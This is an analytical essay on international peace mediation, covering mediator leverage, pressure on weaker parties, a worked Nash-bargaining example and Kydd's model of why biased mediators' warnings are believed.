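# Pressure on the weaker side in international peace mediation

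## What mediators do, and where their leverage comes from

Critics of international peace mediation often accuse mediators of getting agreement by pressing whichever party is least able to refuse. In 2006, for example, according to Nathan's *Towards a new era in international mediation* (2010), African and foreign leaders berated Darfur's rebel leaders and threatened them with sanctions unless they signed a peace agreement with the government of Sudan. One rebel leader signed and the others refused. Nathan, who took part in the African Union's mediation, believes the coercion helped to ruin the agreement.

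In mediation, a third party helps disputants reach an agreement but cannot legally impose one. The United Nations (2012), in its guidance for mediators, includes the parties' consent in the definition. Bercovitch and Jackson (2001), in *Negotiation or Mediation?*, treat mediation as an extension of negotiation in which the disputants seek or accept outside help. The mediator may be a state, an international organization, a private body or an individual. An arbitrator issues a verdict that the parties have agreed beforehand to accept, whereas a party to a mediation may reject every proposal and leave. In enforcement, outside powers use sanctions or troops to make a party comply, and they do not need its consent.

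The line between mediation and enforcement is unclear in practice. Zartman and Touval's *International Mediation* (1985), whose vocabulary the field still uses, excludes the direct use of force from mediation. Yet Beardsley's *Using the Right Tool for the Job* (2013) counts the American diplomat Richard Holbrooke's push for the 1995 Dayton agreement on Bosnia as mediation, although it took place while NATO was bombing Serb positions.

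Consenting to mediation protects a disputant less than it may seem to. Some disputants accept a mediator because they hope for better terms than they could win alone. Others, according to Touval's *Why the U.N. Fails* (1994), fear that refusing would lead the third party to support their enemy. A government that accepts a mediator out of this fear is under pressure before the first meeting. Mediators also have their own interests, such as keeping a rival power out of the region or stopping two allies from fighting each other, and they are seldom indifferent to the terms.

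Mediators usually deal with parties of unequal power. Bercovitch and Jackson found that states tend to negotiate directly when they are roughly equal in power, and that mediation is more common when they are unequal and the conflict is long, complex and intense. A lopsided settlement after mediation therefore proves little by itself, because mediators tend to get lopsided disputes.

### Three roles

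Zartman and Touval distinguish three roles, and one mediator may play all of them in the same talks. A communicator carries messages between parties who cannot or will not speak to each other. Algeria did this in 1980 and 1981, when Iran was holding American diplomats hostage and the United States had frozen Iranian assets. Carnevale and Choi write in *Culture in the Mediation of International Disputes* that the Algerians helped interpret Iran's messages and explained the American offers to Iran. The two governments then exchanged the hostages for the assets and agreed on a procedure for settling their remaining claims.

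A formulator proposes terms that the parties have not thought of, or cannot be seen to propose. In the armistice talks of 1949, Israel wanted Syrian troops back behind an earlier border, and Syria wanted to keep the ground it had taken. Ralph Bunche, the United Nations' acting mediator, had no money or arms to offer either side. He suggested that the Syrians withdraw and that the areas along the border be demilitarized, which gave Israel the withdrawal it wanted and spared Syria from having Israeli troops move in.

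A manipulator, in the technical sense used here, changes what the parties stand to gain or lose, and need not deceive them. In 1954 Italy and Yugoslavia both claimed territory around the port of Trieste, and Yugoslavia was reluctant to give up the port. The United States, mediating with Britain, promised Yugoslavia economic aid to build another port further down the coast, and that offer became the basis of the agreement.

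Zartman and Touval argue that once a mediator manipulates, a two-party negotiation becomes three-sided, and each party must worry that the mediator will join the other. A mediator also needs a stalemate, because a side that expects to win has no reason to settle. It may therefore have to strengthen the losing side for a time to keep it in the contest, which is the opposite of pressing the weaker side, as mediators are accused of doing. Zartman and Touval also think that parties compromise best when they are strong enough to defend the compromise against opponents at home, so on this view a mediator who crushes the weaker party is doing the job badly.

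### Sources of leverage

Leverage is a mediator's ability to influence a party by changing what that party expects from agreeing or refusing. Zartman and Touval trace it to three sources, all of which depend partly on the parties.

The most important is a party's need for a solution that it cannot get without the mediator. Aleksei Kosygin, the Soviet premier, used this need in 1966 at Tashkent, where he was mediating between India and Pakistan after their war over Kashmir: he threatened to call off the mediation. Such a threat works only on a party that expects to do badly without a deal. What a party expects to have if the talks fail is its walk-away value, and the lower that value is, the more the party has to fear from a mediator's departure. (The need is partly a matter of perception, so a mediator can also increase it by persuading a party that its prospects are worse than it thought.)

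Mediators can also shift their support from one side to the other, through arms deliveries, votes at the United Nations, public blame or recognition. At the Lancaster House talks of 1979 on the future of Rhodesia, now Zimbabwe, the British foreign secretary, Lord Carrington, threatened to back the "internal settlement", a deal that the white leadership had made without the guerrilla movements. During the Security Council's debate on the Kashmir war, the Soviet Union also threatened to shift its support away from India, the side to which it was closer.

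Side payments are benefits that the mediator itself provides to make a deal acceptable. In the 1970s, US Secretary of State Henry Kissinger persuaded Israel to give up oil fields in Sinai by promising that the United States would supply oil if Israel could not buy enough elsewhere. A mediator can also withhold such benefits. The Organization of American States and the Inter-American Development Bank have told quarreling Latin American governments that they would receive no development funds until they settled.

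Zartman, in *Development of the Concepts of Negotiation and Mediation and Their Mechanisms*, later listed a fourth source of leverage, the ability to obtain an attractive offer from the other side. As the 1985 article had already noted, mediators cannot safely promise one party more than the other will deliver, so their leverage over each depends on their leverage over the other. It seems to follow that a mediator with little leverage over the stronger party will have few concessions to bring to the weaker one, and will be more tempted to rely on threats.

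A mediator with more ties to a party can threaten to suspend more of them, but suspending them reduces its influence, and the party may respond by expelling it. Zartman and Touval were struck by how little leverage mediators had in their eight case studies. Side payments helped when talks were stuck, but the parties moved mostly because they needed a deal themselves. Eight cases, mostly successes, can't show how common hard pressure is. They do suggest that a mediator with nothing to threaten may still have strong influence over a party that badly needs a deal.

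### Pressure or facilitation

Power mediation is mediation that uses threats, rewards or force as well as communication and proposals. Touval argues for it largely by criticizing the United Nations, which has no army or treasury of its own, so the parties discount its promises. He sees a similar weakness in the European Community. In the spring of 1991 Jacques Delors, the president of its Commission, offered the Yugoslav republics money and a trade agreement if they held their federation together, but the offer carried little weight because he could not commit the member states. The United States, by contrast, actually provided aid to Egypt and Israel, and Touval credits that aid with the concessions that led to the Camp David accords. He concludes that the United Nations should leave mediation to states with resources and a stake in the outcome.

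Peter Carnevale, a psychologist, divided such leverage into "compensation" (rewards) and "pressing" (penalties). He and Choi add that a mediator with closer ties to one side can still succeed, especially if it behaves even-handedly. Beardsley gives two more reasons for using leverage. Parties who are afraid to disarm may need an outside guarantor, and leaders who make unpopular concessions may need someone to blame for them.

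The opposing tradition grew out of the work of John Burton, an Australian who taught in London in the 1960s. Facilitation, in its plain sense, is mediation limited to hosting, carrying messages and improving communication. Burton's version was the problem-solving workshop, a small, unofficial meeting in which representatives of the two sides analyzed their conflict with a panel of academics. Christopher Mitchell, in a history of these workshops, names the absence of coercion as their chief principle, which applied to the adversaries as well as the facilitators. The reasoning came partly from social casework, where the outsider's task is to help clients find their own solutions.

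Burton's first workshop met in December 1965, with representatives from Indonesia, Malaysia and Singapore, during the low-level war known as Konfrontasi. Meetings continued until May 1966, when the governments moved to official talks and ended the conflict. Mitchell sees strong evidence that ideas and drafts from London contributed to the settlement. They may have, but power in Indonesia was passing from Sukarno to Suharto in the same months, which could explain much of the new policy. A second workshop, on Cyprus, preceded a marked easing of tension on the island but produced no settlement. Attempts to bring Israelis and Palestinians together after the 1967 war failed because the Palestinians would not come. Burton later wrote in *Conflict Provention as a Political System* that interactive problem-solving "can deal only with a few special cases".

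Facilitation poses a further difficulty for weaker parties, because a mediator who applies no pressure leaves all other pressures in place. Beardsley treats the peace process in Aceh as a model of light-handed success. Martti Ahtisaari, a former president of Finland, helped the Indonesian government and a separatist movement reach an agreement there without any means of rewarding or punishing them. But the momentum came from the 2004 tsunami and the Indonesian army's gains, so the rebels were negotiating under coercion even though Ahtisaari applied none.

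Power mediation has had worse failures. Outside governments pushed hard for the Arusha Accords of 1993 in Rwanda and promised a peacekeeping force, which arrived late and weaker than expected. Beardsley argues that the pressure produced an agreement that nobody was then willing to uphold, and that this left the Tutsi and moderate Hutu exposed to the genocide of 1994. He would use heavy leverage only to stop mass killing that is under way or about to start. Nathan is stricter. He holds that a mediator should never punish a party or endorse its punishment, because the party will then distrust the mediator as a team distrusts a biased referee. He admits that penalties have sometimes helped to end conflicts, and his rule still allows other governments to impose them, which may protect the mediator's reputation but does little for the party being punished.

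Many mediators cannot follow Touval's advice because they have no access to leverage. Beardsley (2009) notes in *Intervention without leverage* that such third parties conduct a substantial share of all mediation.

### Weaker, dependent and pliable parties

People who accuse mediators of pressing the weak often conflate weakness, dependence and pliability. The weaker side is the party that would fare worse than the other without a deal, whatever the size of its army. A dependent party relies on the mediator for arms, money, recognition or protection. A pliable party is easier to persuade, perhaps because it trusts the mediator or has no information of its own.

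Suppose three countries share a river. Upland has built a dam near the source, and Midland and Lowland want a treaty on how fast Upland may fill the reservoir. A great power offers to mediate. If the talks fail, Upland will fill the reservoir as it pleases. Midland will then lose a twentieth of its harvest, and Lowland will lose half because, unlike Midland, it has no wells. Lowland is therefore the weaker side, even though it has the largest army, since the dam is too far away for the army to reach. The dependent party is Upland, because the mediator services its air force and guarantees its loans, whereas Lowland buys its weapons elsewhere and owes the mediator nothing. Midland is the pliable party, because its new government employs no hydrologists and believes whatever forecasts the mediator shows it.

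Each of these countries is susceptible to a different kind of pressure. The mediator can withhold spare parts from Upland, show Midland an alarming forecast, or tell Lowland that it will leave on Friday. A journalist who heard about the spare parts could correctly report that the mediator was using pressure, but it would be pressure on the strongest party at the table. The threat to leave is harder to judge, because the mediator may announce it to all three delegations in the same words even though only Lowland will worry about it.

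In real disputes these properties often coincide. A small armed movement may have poor prospects in the war and also need the mediator for money and recognition. When such a movement gives way, it is impossible to tell from the case alone which property attracted the pressure, or which made it effective. Cases in which the properties do not coincide are more informative, especially those in which the stronger side is the one that depends on the mediator.

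### Evidence of unequal pressure

An unequal treaty is weak evidence that the mediator pressed one side harder than the other. Lowland would probably have had to accept poor terms from Upland even without a mediator, and a treaty that gives it little may still give it more than direct talks would have. The mediator's conduct is better evidence of unequal pressure.

Successive drafts of an agreement can show which side the mediator asked to concede, and how much. Concessions should be measured against what each party held, or could expect to hold without a deal, because a party that opens with an extravagant claim can give up much of it and lose nothing. A mediator can also ask far more of one side for reasons other than that side's weakness. In the Rhodesian talks, for example, the United States wanted majority rule as a matter of principle, and this required the white minority to make the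 enormous concession of giving up its hold on the state.

Assessing a mediator's pressure requires asking who would carry out each threat. A mediator that tells Lowland its crops will fail without a treaty is making a forecast, which may be honest, whereas saying that it will block emergency grain is a threat. The assessment should also include promised rewards, since a mediator can offer one party a reward for signing and the other only a penalty for refusing. It should also consider the harm to the recipient, as the identical warnings to the three river states show.

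What the mediator told each side matters as much. Zartman and Touval allow a communicator to be tactful and to word messages palatably, as long as the messages stay accurate. A mediator breaks that rule if it tells Lowland that Upland's offer is final while telling Upland that Lowland expects a better one. Carnevale and Choi distinguish bias of source, which is the mediator's closer ties to one party, from bias of content, which is favoritism in what the mediator does or proposes. Closer ties alone do not show that the mediator put unequal pressure on the two sides. A mediator can also apply unequal pressure while making a display of balance. At Tashkent, Kosygin alternated whether he named India or Pakistan first, but this does not show what he told each delegation in private.

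The parties' testimony needs to be treated with care because they have reasons to exaggerate. Zartman and Touval observed that disputants call the mediator a tool of the enemy when they want better terms or an excuse to leave. A leader who has made an unpopular concession may also prefer to say that a foreign power forced it on him, and Beardsley counts this cover among the services a strong mediator provides. Letters, drafts and notes from the time are stronger evidence than memoirs, and an admission by the mediator's officials is stronger evidence than a complaint from the party that gave way.

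## Why a mediator who wants agreement presses the side that can least refuse

A mediator can press one side harder without favoring the other. This happens when the mediator wants an agreement, cares little about the terms, and asks for concessions where it is most likely to get them. The hypothetical numbers below make the argument easier to check.

### A worked example

Two sides, A and B, are dividing 100 points, which might stand for territory or money. If the talks fail, A expects to have 60 and B expects to have 15, so B is the weaker side. Fighting or delay would destroy the other 25. A demands 80 and B demands 45. Together they demand 125, so to reach a deal they must give up 25 points between them.

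A can come down by 20 points before it would do better to leave, and B can come down by 30. These distances are their room to yield. Either side may refuse long before it reaches its limit, out of pride or in the hope of a better offer, and the mediator does not know where it will stop. Suppose the mediator considers every stopping point within a side's room equally likely. The chance that A accepts a concession of *a* points is then 1 − *a*/20, and the chance that B accepts a concession of *b* points is 1 − *b*/30. If the sides decide independently, the chance that both accept is

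(1 − *a*/20)(1 − *b*/30), where *a* + *b* = 25.

The mediator chooses *a* and *b* to maximize this chance. After the concessions, A is 20 − *a* points above its walk-away value and B is 30 − *b* points above its own. These two gains add up to 25. The product of two numbers with a fixed sum is largest when they are equal, so each gain should be 12.5. A therefore gives up 7.5 points and B gives up 17.5, and the terms are 72.5 to 27.5. A accepts with a probability of 62.5% and B with a probability of about 42%, so the chance of agreement is about 26%. If the mediator had asked each side for 12.5 points, the chance would have been about 22%.

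B thus makes 70% of the concessions, although the mediator favors neither side. If A and B changed places, the mediator would ask A for the 17.5 points.

The same terms are also the Nash bargaining solution. In *The Bargaining Problem*, Nash (1950) asked what two rational people should expect to gain from an opportunity to make a deal, and he required the answer to meet four conditions. The two never settle for one deal when another would be better for both. Removing options they would not have chosen anyway does not change their choice. If their positions are exactly alike, they gain equally, which was Nash's way of assuming equal bargaining skill. The units used to measure each person's satisfaction do not affect the outcome. The only outcome that meets all these conditions is the one with the largest product of the two sides' gains over having no deal. When they are bargaining over money,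 and each values every extra dollar about as much as the last, they split the gain in half. In the example, the gain from agreement is 25 points, and each side gets 12.5.

The two answers match because the mediator's formula is the product of the gains divided by 600. The match depends on the assumption that each side's chance of accepting falls in a straight line. Nash's bargainers had no mediator, and each knew the other's preferences fully.

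B could complain that it receives little more than a quarter of the total, and A could reply that both sides gain equally from the agreement. Both would be right, because the Nash solution divides only the gain from agreeing and treats the walk-away values as given, regardless of how the sides got them.

### Adding a threat

Suppose the mediator now threatens to cut off food aid to B if the talks fail, which lowers B's walk-away value from 15 to 5. B's room to yield grows to 40 points, and the gains from agreement now total 35. By the same reasoning, each side should gain 17.5, so B gives up 22.5 points and A gives up 2.5. The chance of agreement rises to about 38%. A threat of the same size against A would lower A's walk-away value to 50. Each side would then give up 12.5 points, and the chance of agreement would be about 34%.

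| Mediator's approach | A gives up | B gives up | Terms, A to B | Chance of agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal concessions, no threat | 12.5 | 12.5 | 67.5 to 32.5 | 22% |
| Best division, no threat | 7.5 | 17.5 | 72.5 to 27.5 | 26% |
| 10-point threat against B | 2.5 | 22.5 | 77.5 to 22.5 | 38% |
| 10-point threat against A | 12.5 | 12.5 | 67.5 to 32.5 | 34% |

A mediator who judges success only by whether the sides agree will therefore threaten B. The threat makes agreement more likely, but if the mediator carries it out whenever the talks fail, B's average result falls from about 18 points to about 12.

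Both threats add 10 points to the gains from agreement, but one gives a 38% chance of agreement and the other 34% because the model measures each concession against the room of the side that makes it, and B began with more room. B's low walk-away value is not the direct cause. If A had demanded 90 and B only 35, with the original walk-away values, the best terms without a threat would still be 72.5 to 27.5, but A would give up 17.5 points and B only 7.5. The threat against A would then give a 38% chance of agreement, compared with 34% for the threat against B. The two threats would work equally well if both sides had equal room, or if a side's willingness to accept depended on how many points it gained rather than on how much of its room it gave up.

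In this model, the walk-away values determine the terms, while the opening demands determine which side appears to concede more and which side is more useful to threaten. The case for threatening the weaker side applies mainly when that side demands far more than it could get without a deal. This is probably common. Zartman observes in *Justice in Negotiation* that parties usually justify their opening positions with principles that award everything to one side, such as "finders keepers". Even if both parties open this way, the weak one can concede more than the strong one before it would rather leave.

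The model also assumes that B believes the threat, that making it has no downside for the mediator, and that B becomes readier to yield as its prospects worsen. The last assumption is the most doubtful. Zartman points out that pain often increases a party's resistance, and that a party under pressure tends to think worse of its opponent, which gives it a reason to hold out. If the threat to cut off food aid made B's leaders angrier but no more flexible, the mediator would have harmed B without bringing agreement any closer.

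### Keeping the stronger side in the talks

A mediator also has to consider how the side it threatens can respond. Either side can end the mediation by leaving, but A would be left with 60 points and B with 15. A's threat to leave is therefore easier to believe, at least while B has no other mediator or ally to turn to.

Even a small risk of losing A can decide which side the mediator should threaten. In the version of the example where A demands 90 and B demands 35, threatening A works better when there is no such risk. If the threat carries more than a one-in-nine risk that A will dismiss the mediator, the mediator does better to threaten B.

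Mediators have reasons to avoid being dismissed. Zartman (2008), in *Negotiation and Conflict Management*, notes that small and medium-sized states have few other instruments of foreign policy, and that mediating makes them more useful to stronger allies and more independent of them. Norway, for example, had to keep its role in the Oslo talks of 1993. Private mediators have a reputation to build or protect.

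A mediator may also want something from the stronger party. Algeria apparently hoped that its help in the Iranian hostage crisis would win goodwill in the United States, which was supporting Morocco against the Algerian-backed Polisario movement in Western Sahara. This motive would have given Algeria a reason to press Iran harder than it pressed the United States, though it does not show that Algeria did so.

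The weaker side has some influence, because the mediator needs its consent too. As Zartman puts it, parties welcome a mediator only so far as it has leverage over the other side. If the mediator never asks anything of the stronger side, the weaker side has little reason to stay except fear of what will happen if it leaves. A party can also try to avoid pressure by choosing a mediator too weak to apply it. *Intervention without leverage* suggests that parties do this when they suspect the other side is using the talks to stall, and finds that weak mediators are more common where one side has strong incentives to stall. Choosing a weak mediator also preserves a party's freedom to leave, which Beardsley says heavy leverage takes away. But that freedom may be worth little to a party with a low walk-away value.

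### How weak parties resist

Weak parties often negotiate with strong ones and gain something. If power decided everything, the weak would avoid such talks and the strong would not need them. Zartman calls this the Structuralists' Paradox. Much of the answer depends on what "weak" means. In *Power and Tactics in International Negotiation*, Habeeb argues that military capability alone is a misleading measure of power. Its effect on a negotiation depends on how committed each side is to a settlement, how far each could achieve its preferred outcome alone, and how many workable alternatives each has. A small state may therefore be strong on one issue.

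Zartman tests the paradox against ten case studies that he and Jeffrey Rubin had published in *Power and Negotiation*. In the unequal cases, the stronger party usually began with a take-it-or-leave-it offer. If the weaker party hesitated, the stronger one threatened to make refusal more painful, much as the mediator does to B in the example. None of the weaker states submitted. Andorra, bargaining over trade with the European Community, played France and Spain against each other and bypassed both to appeal directly to the Community. Canada walked out of its free-trade talks with the United States and made a procedure for settling disputes a condition of its agreement. When the United States wanted Indonesia to reduce its ties with Communist China in the early 1950s, the Indonesians warned that too much pressure would lead them to see the Americans as enemies.

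Most of the weaker parties got results that were at least fair. Zartman also found that the unequal negotiations often went more smoothly than those between equals, who spent much of their effort preserving their equality. For example, Mali and Burkina Faso, two of the poorest states in West Africa, each tried to dominate the other in talks over a disputed border. They reached a conclusion only because both cared about their relations with France, the former colonial power.

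Most of these findings fit the worked example, though they seem to contradict it, once the weaker party's tactics are treated as changes in the numbers. Suppose that, with the original demands and walk-away values, B finds another source of aid, which raises its walk-away value from 15 to 25. The best terms become 67.5 to 32.5, which are better for B, but the chance of agreement falls from 26% to 14%. Suppose instead that B finds an ally that can make a breakdown of the talks more damaging to A, which lowers A's walk-away value by 10 points. B gets the same 32.5 points, but the chance of agreement rises to 34%, so an ally that can hurt A helps B more than one that can only support B.

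If B instead commits itself, convincing everyone that it will accept nothing below 35, its room to yield shrinks to 10 points. The best terms are then 62.5 to 37.5, the most B gets in any version of the example, but the chance of agreement is only 3%. This is the dilemma of toughness that Zartman describes, in which being tough makes a favorable agreement more likely but any agreement less likely. Commitment to a particular claim makes a side hard to move, but commitment can also weaken a side if it is desperate for a settlement of any kind. Leaders who hold a sacred claim and are running out of food may be committed in both ways.

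Some refusals do not fit the numbers. According to Zartman, who treats each side's idea of justice as a veto, weaker parties under great pressure often prefer continued conflict to a settlement they consider unjust. In the long negotiations over Namibia, which South Africa ruled, neither side would accept the other's principle. The talks succeeded in 1988 through an exchange in which South African troops left Namibia and Cuban troops left neighboring Angola. Zartman credits the balance of this exchange, but in his account of mediation he also says that the stalemate had by then become intolerable to both Angola and South Africa. We therefore can't tell from this case how much the agreement owed to a fair formula and how much to exhaustion.

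The successes of weak parties are limited evidence because most of the ten cases concerned trade, aid or water rather than war, and because the stronger party usually wanted to preserve the relationship. Zartman himself expects Egypt's and Indonesia's tactics to stop working if the United States stops caring about good relations with them. Nepal had little room for such tactics in its water negotiations with India, because it could hardly turn to China for help across the Himalayas. In a civil war, the government may want no relationship with the rebels.

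The other reason is that a mediator can take these defenses away. When B finds another source of aid, agreement becomes less likely, so a mediator who measures success by agreements has an interest in closing that source. Zartman lists the ability to block other options among a mediator's means of leverage, alongside those he and Touval had described earlier. Chester Crocker, the American diplomat who mediated between Angola and South Africa in the 1980s, used to call his mediation "the only game in town". There is a good reason to block other options, since rival mediators can end up outbidding one another, but doing so also deprives a weak party of the outside help that Zartman's cases show to be so useful. Mediation may itself provide that help, as when Egypt brought in the United States to obtain concessions from Israel.

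### The balance of power as a defense

Defenders of pressure can reply that the stronger side will refuse terms that do not reflect the balance of power. This argument is realist in that it treats power as the main cause of what states do. In the example, A would certainly reject an equal division, because it expects 60 points without a deal. A mediator who insisted on equality would prolong the dispute, and in a war the weaker side would probably suffer most from the delay. On this view, a mediator who tells B to accept less is only describing B's bargaining position accurately.

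Zartman considers a version of this argument, that mediators should pursue whatever terms are attainable, even if those terms reflect power more than justice. He objects that a party that considers the terms unjust will try to overturn them at the first opportunity, and that a settlement that violates international norms weakens those norms elsewhere. He does not think either objection is decisive, because holding out for just terms may allow the killing to continue. In discussing ceasefires, he adds that near-term predictions are generally more reliable than distant ones. A mediator can be sure that a continuing war will cause deaths, but can only guess whether a bad settlement will cause more deaths later.

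The realist argument is sound, but it supports less than its defenders need. The balance of power rules out any terms that give A less than 60 points or B less than 15. Any split from 60–40 to 85–15 would still leave both sides at least as well off as they would be without a deal. The mediator chooses which of these splits to propose, so it can't attribute its whole proposal to the balance of power.

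The argument is weaker still as a defense of threats. When the mediator threatens to cut off food aid, the best terms for B fall from 27.5 points to 22.5, although A is no stronger. The mediator has changed the balance that its terms were supposed to reflect. Nash avoided this problem in 1950 by considering only cases in which neither bargainer could affect the welfare of the other without the other's consent. He took up threats between the bargainers in *Two-Person Cooperative Games* (1953). Neither paper shows that terms are fair merely because an outsider has worsened one side's prospects.

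A defender of the aid cut could answer that the mediator's own power is part of the balance. If 10 of B's 15 points came from the mediator's aid, B was never as strong as it seemed, and the mediator has no duty to keep supporting its bargaining position. Whether this is right depends on what the mediator would have done without talks. If it would have ended the aid anyway, B's true walk-away value was 5. If it would have continued the aid, or will restore it as soon as B signs, the cut is a penalty for refusing. Outsiders may struggle to tell which is true, particularly when the donor government has not decided what it would otherwise have done.

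Terms that rest on a threat also depend on how long the threat lasts. Beardsley calls the incentives that heavy-handed mediators create "artificial", because they fade as the mediator loses interest or influence. In the example, once the aid is safe, B would have good reason to reopen the terms, though it need not tear up the agreement, since 22.5 points is still better than its original 15. Something similar happened after the 1992 Earth Summit in Rio de Janeiro, where the developed countries largely imposed their environmental agenda. Within five years, according to Zartman, the developing countries were planning to scuttle the deal because the other side was not honoring its part.

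Werner and Yuen (2005) explain in *Making and Keeping Peace* that the terms of a strong agreement help protect it by making a breach more harmful to the side that commits it, improving monitoring or rewarding cooperation. Beardsley would use peacekeepers to maintain outside pressure after the signing, but he admits that countries willing to stay indefinitely are hard to find.

A mediator strong enough to change the balance can also change it in B's favor. In the example, a threat against A would have raised the chance of agreement from 26% to 34% and given B 32.5 points. Threatening B instead makes agreement four percentage points more likely but gives B 10 fewer points. In a very deadly war, a mediator might reasonably decide that the extra chance was worth it. It would then have to defend the threat by the lives it expected to save, and show evidence that pressing A was less likely to work.

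## Why advice to concede is believed or doubted: biased mediators

A mediator that cannot make threats of its own can still press a party to concede by warning that its opponent will otherwise fight. The warning works only if the party believes it, and the party has reason to doubt it, because a mediator that wants an agreement might give the same warning even if it were false. Kydd (2003), in *Which Side Are You On?*, used a mathematical model of bargaining to conclude that a party will believe such a warning only from a mediator that is at least partly on its side.

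### Kydd's model

Players 1 and 2 are dividing something worth 1. Player 1 holds a share *s* and demands *x*, which would leave 1 − *x* for player 2, who either accepts or fights. Player 1 would win a war, and take everything, with probability *p*. Fighting reduces their payoffs by *c*₁ and *c*₂, so player 1 expects *p* − *c*₁ from a war and player 2 expects 1 − *p* − *c*₂.

Player 1 does not know *c*₂, which is equally likely to take any value between 0 and *k*. If *c*₂ is below *s* − *p*, player 2 is resolute and would rather fight than leave player 1 with its present share. If *c*₂ is higher, player 2 is reluctant and will accept the status quo.

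In Kydd's numerical illustration, *s* is 0.6, *p* and *k* are both 0.4, and *c*₁ is 0.3. Player 2 is then equally likely to be resolute or reluctant. Player 1 is the weaker side, because it expects only 0.1 from a war while player 2 expects at least 0.2. Player 1 could keep all of its 0.6 and risk war with any resolute opponent, or cut its share to 0.4, which would satisfy every opponent. Its best choice is to keep 0.45 and accept a 12.5% risk of war.

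The mediator now receives a private signal about player 2, which is correct 60% of the time, and reports it to player 1, truthfully or not. Economists call such a message cheap talk because it affects payoffs only by changing what the listener believes. Player 1 keeps 0.5 if it believes the signal was "reluctant", but only about 0.42 if it believes the signal was "resolute".

### Why player 1 doubts a neutral mediator

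Suppose the signal is "reluctant". If the mediator reports it truthfully, player 1 asks for more, and the risk of war is 20% because the signal may be wrong. If the mediator lies and says that player 2 will fight, player 1 asks for less and the risk falls to about 3%. A mediator who cares only about avoiding war will therefore lie. When the signal is "resolute", the mediator has no reason to lie, so player 1 hears that player 2 will fight whichever signal the mediator receives.

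Player 1 can work this out, so it ignores the warning even when the warning is true. It keeps 0.45, as it would have done without a mediator.

A mediator that favors neither side still has a reason to lie if it wants peace. Fey and Ramsay (2010) point out in *When is Shuttle Diplomacy Worth the Commute?* that a mediator could credibly pass on what it knew if it had no preference between the two sides or between war and peace. But people who volunteer to mediate usually prefer peace.

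### How much bias makes a warning credible

The parameter β measures how much the mediator cares about player 1's share. It is zero for a neutral mediator, one for a mediator that values the share as much as player 1 does, and negative for a mediator that favors player 2. The mediator gets β*x* from a settlement and β*p* − *c*ₘ from a war, where *c*ₘ is its own loss from the fighting. Kydd sets *c*ₘ at 0.3.

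After a "reluctant" signal, telling the truth leads to a settlement at 0.5 with a probability of 80% and to war with a probability of 20%. The mediator's expected payoff is

0.8 × 0.5β + 0.2 × (0.4β − 0.3) = 0.48β − 0.06.

The same calculation for a lie gives about 0.416β − 0.01. The mediator does better by telling the truth only if β is above about 0.8. Such a mediator cares enough about player 1's share to accept the extra risk of letting that player ask for more.

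After a "resolute" signal, the mediator gets about 0.416β − 0.015 from telling the truth and 0.47β − 0.09 from lying, so telling the truth is better for it as long as β is below about 1.4. A mediator with a stronger bias would urge player 1 to stand firm even when player 1 would prefer to concede if it knew the facts. Player 1 can therefore believe a mediator whose bias lies between these two limits.

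Both limits are proportional to *c*ₘ, so a mediator that would lose a tenth as much from a war needs only a tenth of the bias. A distant sympathizer that would lose little from the war may therefore be more credible than a close ally that would lose a lot.

Kydd writes that mediation reduces the likelihood of conflict, but with his numbers honest advice leaves it unchanged on average. The two signals are equally likely, and the risk of war is 20% after one and 5% after the other, which averages 12.5%, the same as without advice. Player 1 gains slightly, because it asks for more when that is safer. If *k* is 0.8, player 2 is probably reluctant, and player 1 would concede nothing without advice. Honest advice then lowers the risk of war from 25% to about 21%.

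### The friend as the source of pressure

The mediator in the previous section wanted agreement and asked for concessions wherever it expected to get them. If the party under pressure understands this motive, warnings alone will not persuade it to concede. The mediator must then change the party's prospects with threats or rewards, or find someone the party trusts to deliver the warning. Advice to yield is most persuasive to a weak party when it comes from the party's own friend, because the friend would have told it to hold out if that were safe.

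This trust can be misplaced. Suppose player 1 thinks that β is 1 when it is 0.5, because its friend has come to care more about ending the crisis. After a "reluctant" signal, the friend will lie, and player 1 will believe the lie and concede about 0.08 more than it needs to. The lower risk of war makes up for most of this loss, but the friend has made that trade-off for player 1. A pliable party runs the same risk with any mediator, because it does not consider what the mediator wants.

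Kydd illustrates the argument with two wars. After Argentina seized the Falkland Islands in 1982, US Secretary of State Alexander Haig sent an envoy to tell General Galtieri, the head of the Argentine junta, that Britain would fight. Galtieri replied, "Why are you telling me this? The British won't fight." Haig was right, but he later admitted that he sympathized with Britain, so he would have had reason to give the warning even if it were false. In 1999, during NATO's bombing of Serbia over Kosovo, the Russian envoy Viktor Chernomyrdin went to Belgrade. According to a Russian source, the Russians told Slobodan Milosevic, the Serbian leader, to take the threat of a ground invasion seriously. Milosevic accepted NATO's terms.

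The contrast fits the model, but neither case isolates the effect of trust. Haig's envoy forecast Britain's intentions but also stated America's, saying that the United States would support Britain. Milosevic had been under bombardment for months. Kydd cites a rival account in which Russia's preferences were no longer aligned with Milosevic's and the invasion threat mattered little. If that account is right, Milosevic may have yielded because he was losing Russia's support, whatever he thought of its advice.

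Kydd (2002), in an earlier draft of the article, argues that NATO wanted a mediator that leaned toward Serbia, because only such a mediator could convince Serbia that NATO was serious. A party that lacks resolve has less to gain from a mediator who may reveal this. It may accept one anyway if others would treat a refusal as a sign of weakness.

Friendly mediators who know the opponent well enough to judge its resolve are scarce, because the contacts that provide this knowledge can also create sympathy for the opponent. Haig understood the British because he had worked with them for years, but the same association made him useless to Argentina. One answer is to use several mediators with opposite loyalties. *Bias and balance in civil war mediation* (2023) recommends this for a different reason, which is that each side needs reassurance that the other will keep its promises.

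### Reputation and independent information

Kydd's model covers a single dispute, but the United Nations and some governments mediate repeatedly. A neutral mediator might tell the truth in one dispute so that it will be believed in later ones. This would not work with Kydd's numbers, because being believed does not lower the average risk of war, so a mediator who cares only about that risk has no reason to protect its credibility.

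In the variant where *k* is 0.8, the mediator benefits from being believed, which would lower the risk of war by an average of 3.75 percentage points in each later dispute. Lying after a "reluctant" signal would lower the risk in the present dispute by about 4.5 points. If every lie were discovered and one lie destroyed the mediator's credibility for good, the mediator would stay honest as long as each dispute mattered to it at least 55% as much as the one before. But a successful lie is hard to detect, because Player 2 accepts the generous offer and nobody learns whether it would have fought over a smaller one.

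The other assumption open to challenge is that the mediator already knows something player 1 does not. Kydd mentions intelligence services and research as possible sources, and he recognizes that a party willing to bluff its opponent will bluff the mediator too. Fey and Ramsay go further and prove that mediation can achieve nothing that direct talks could not, whatever the mediator's bias, when the uncertainty is about each side's own costs of fighting and the mediator knows only what the two sides tell it.

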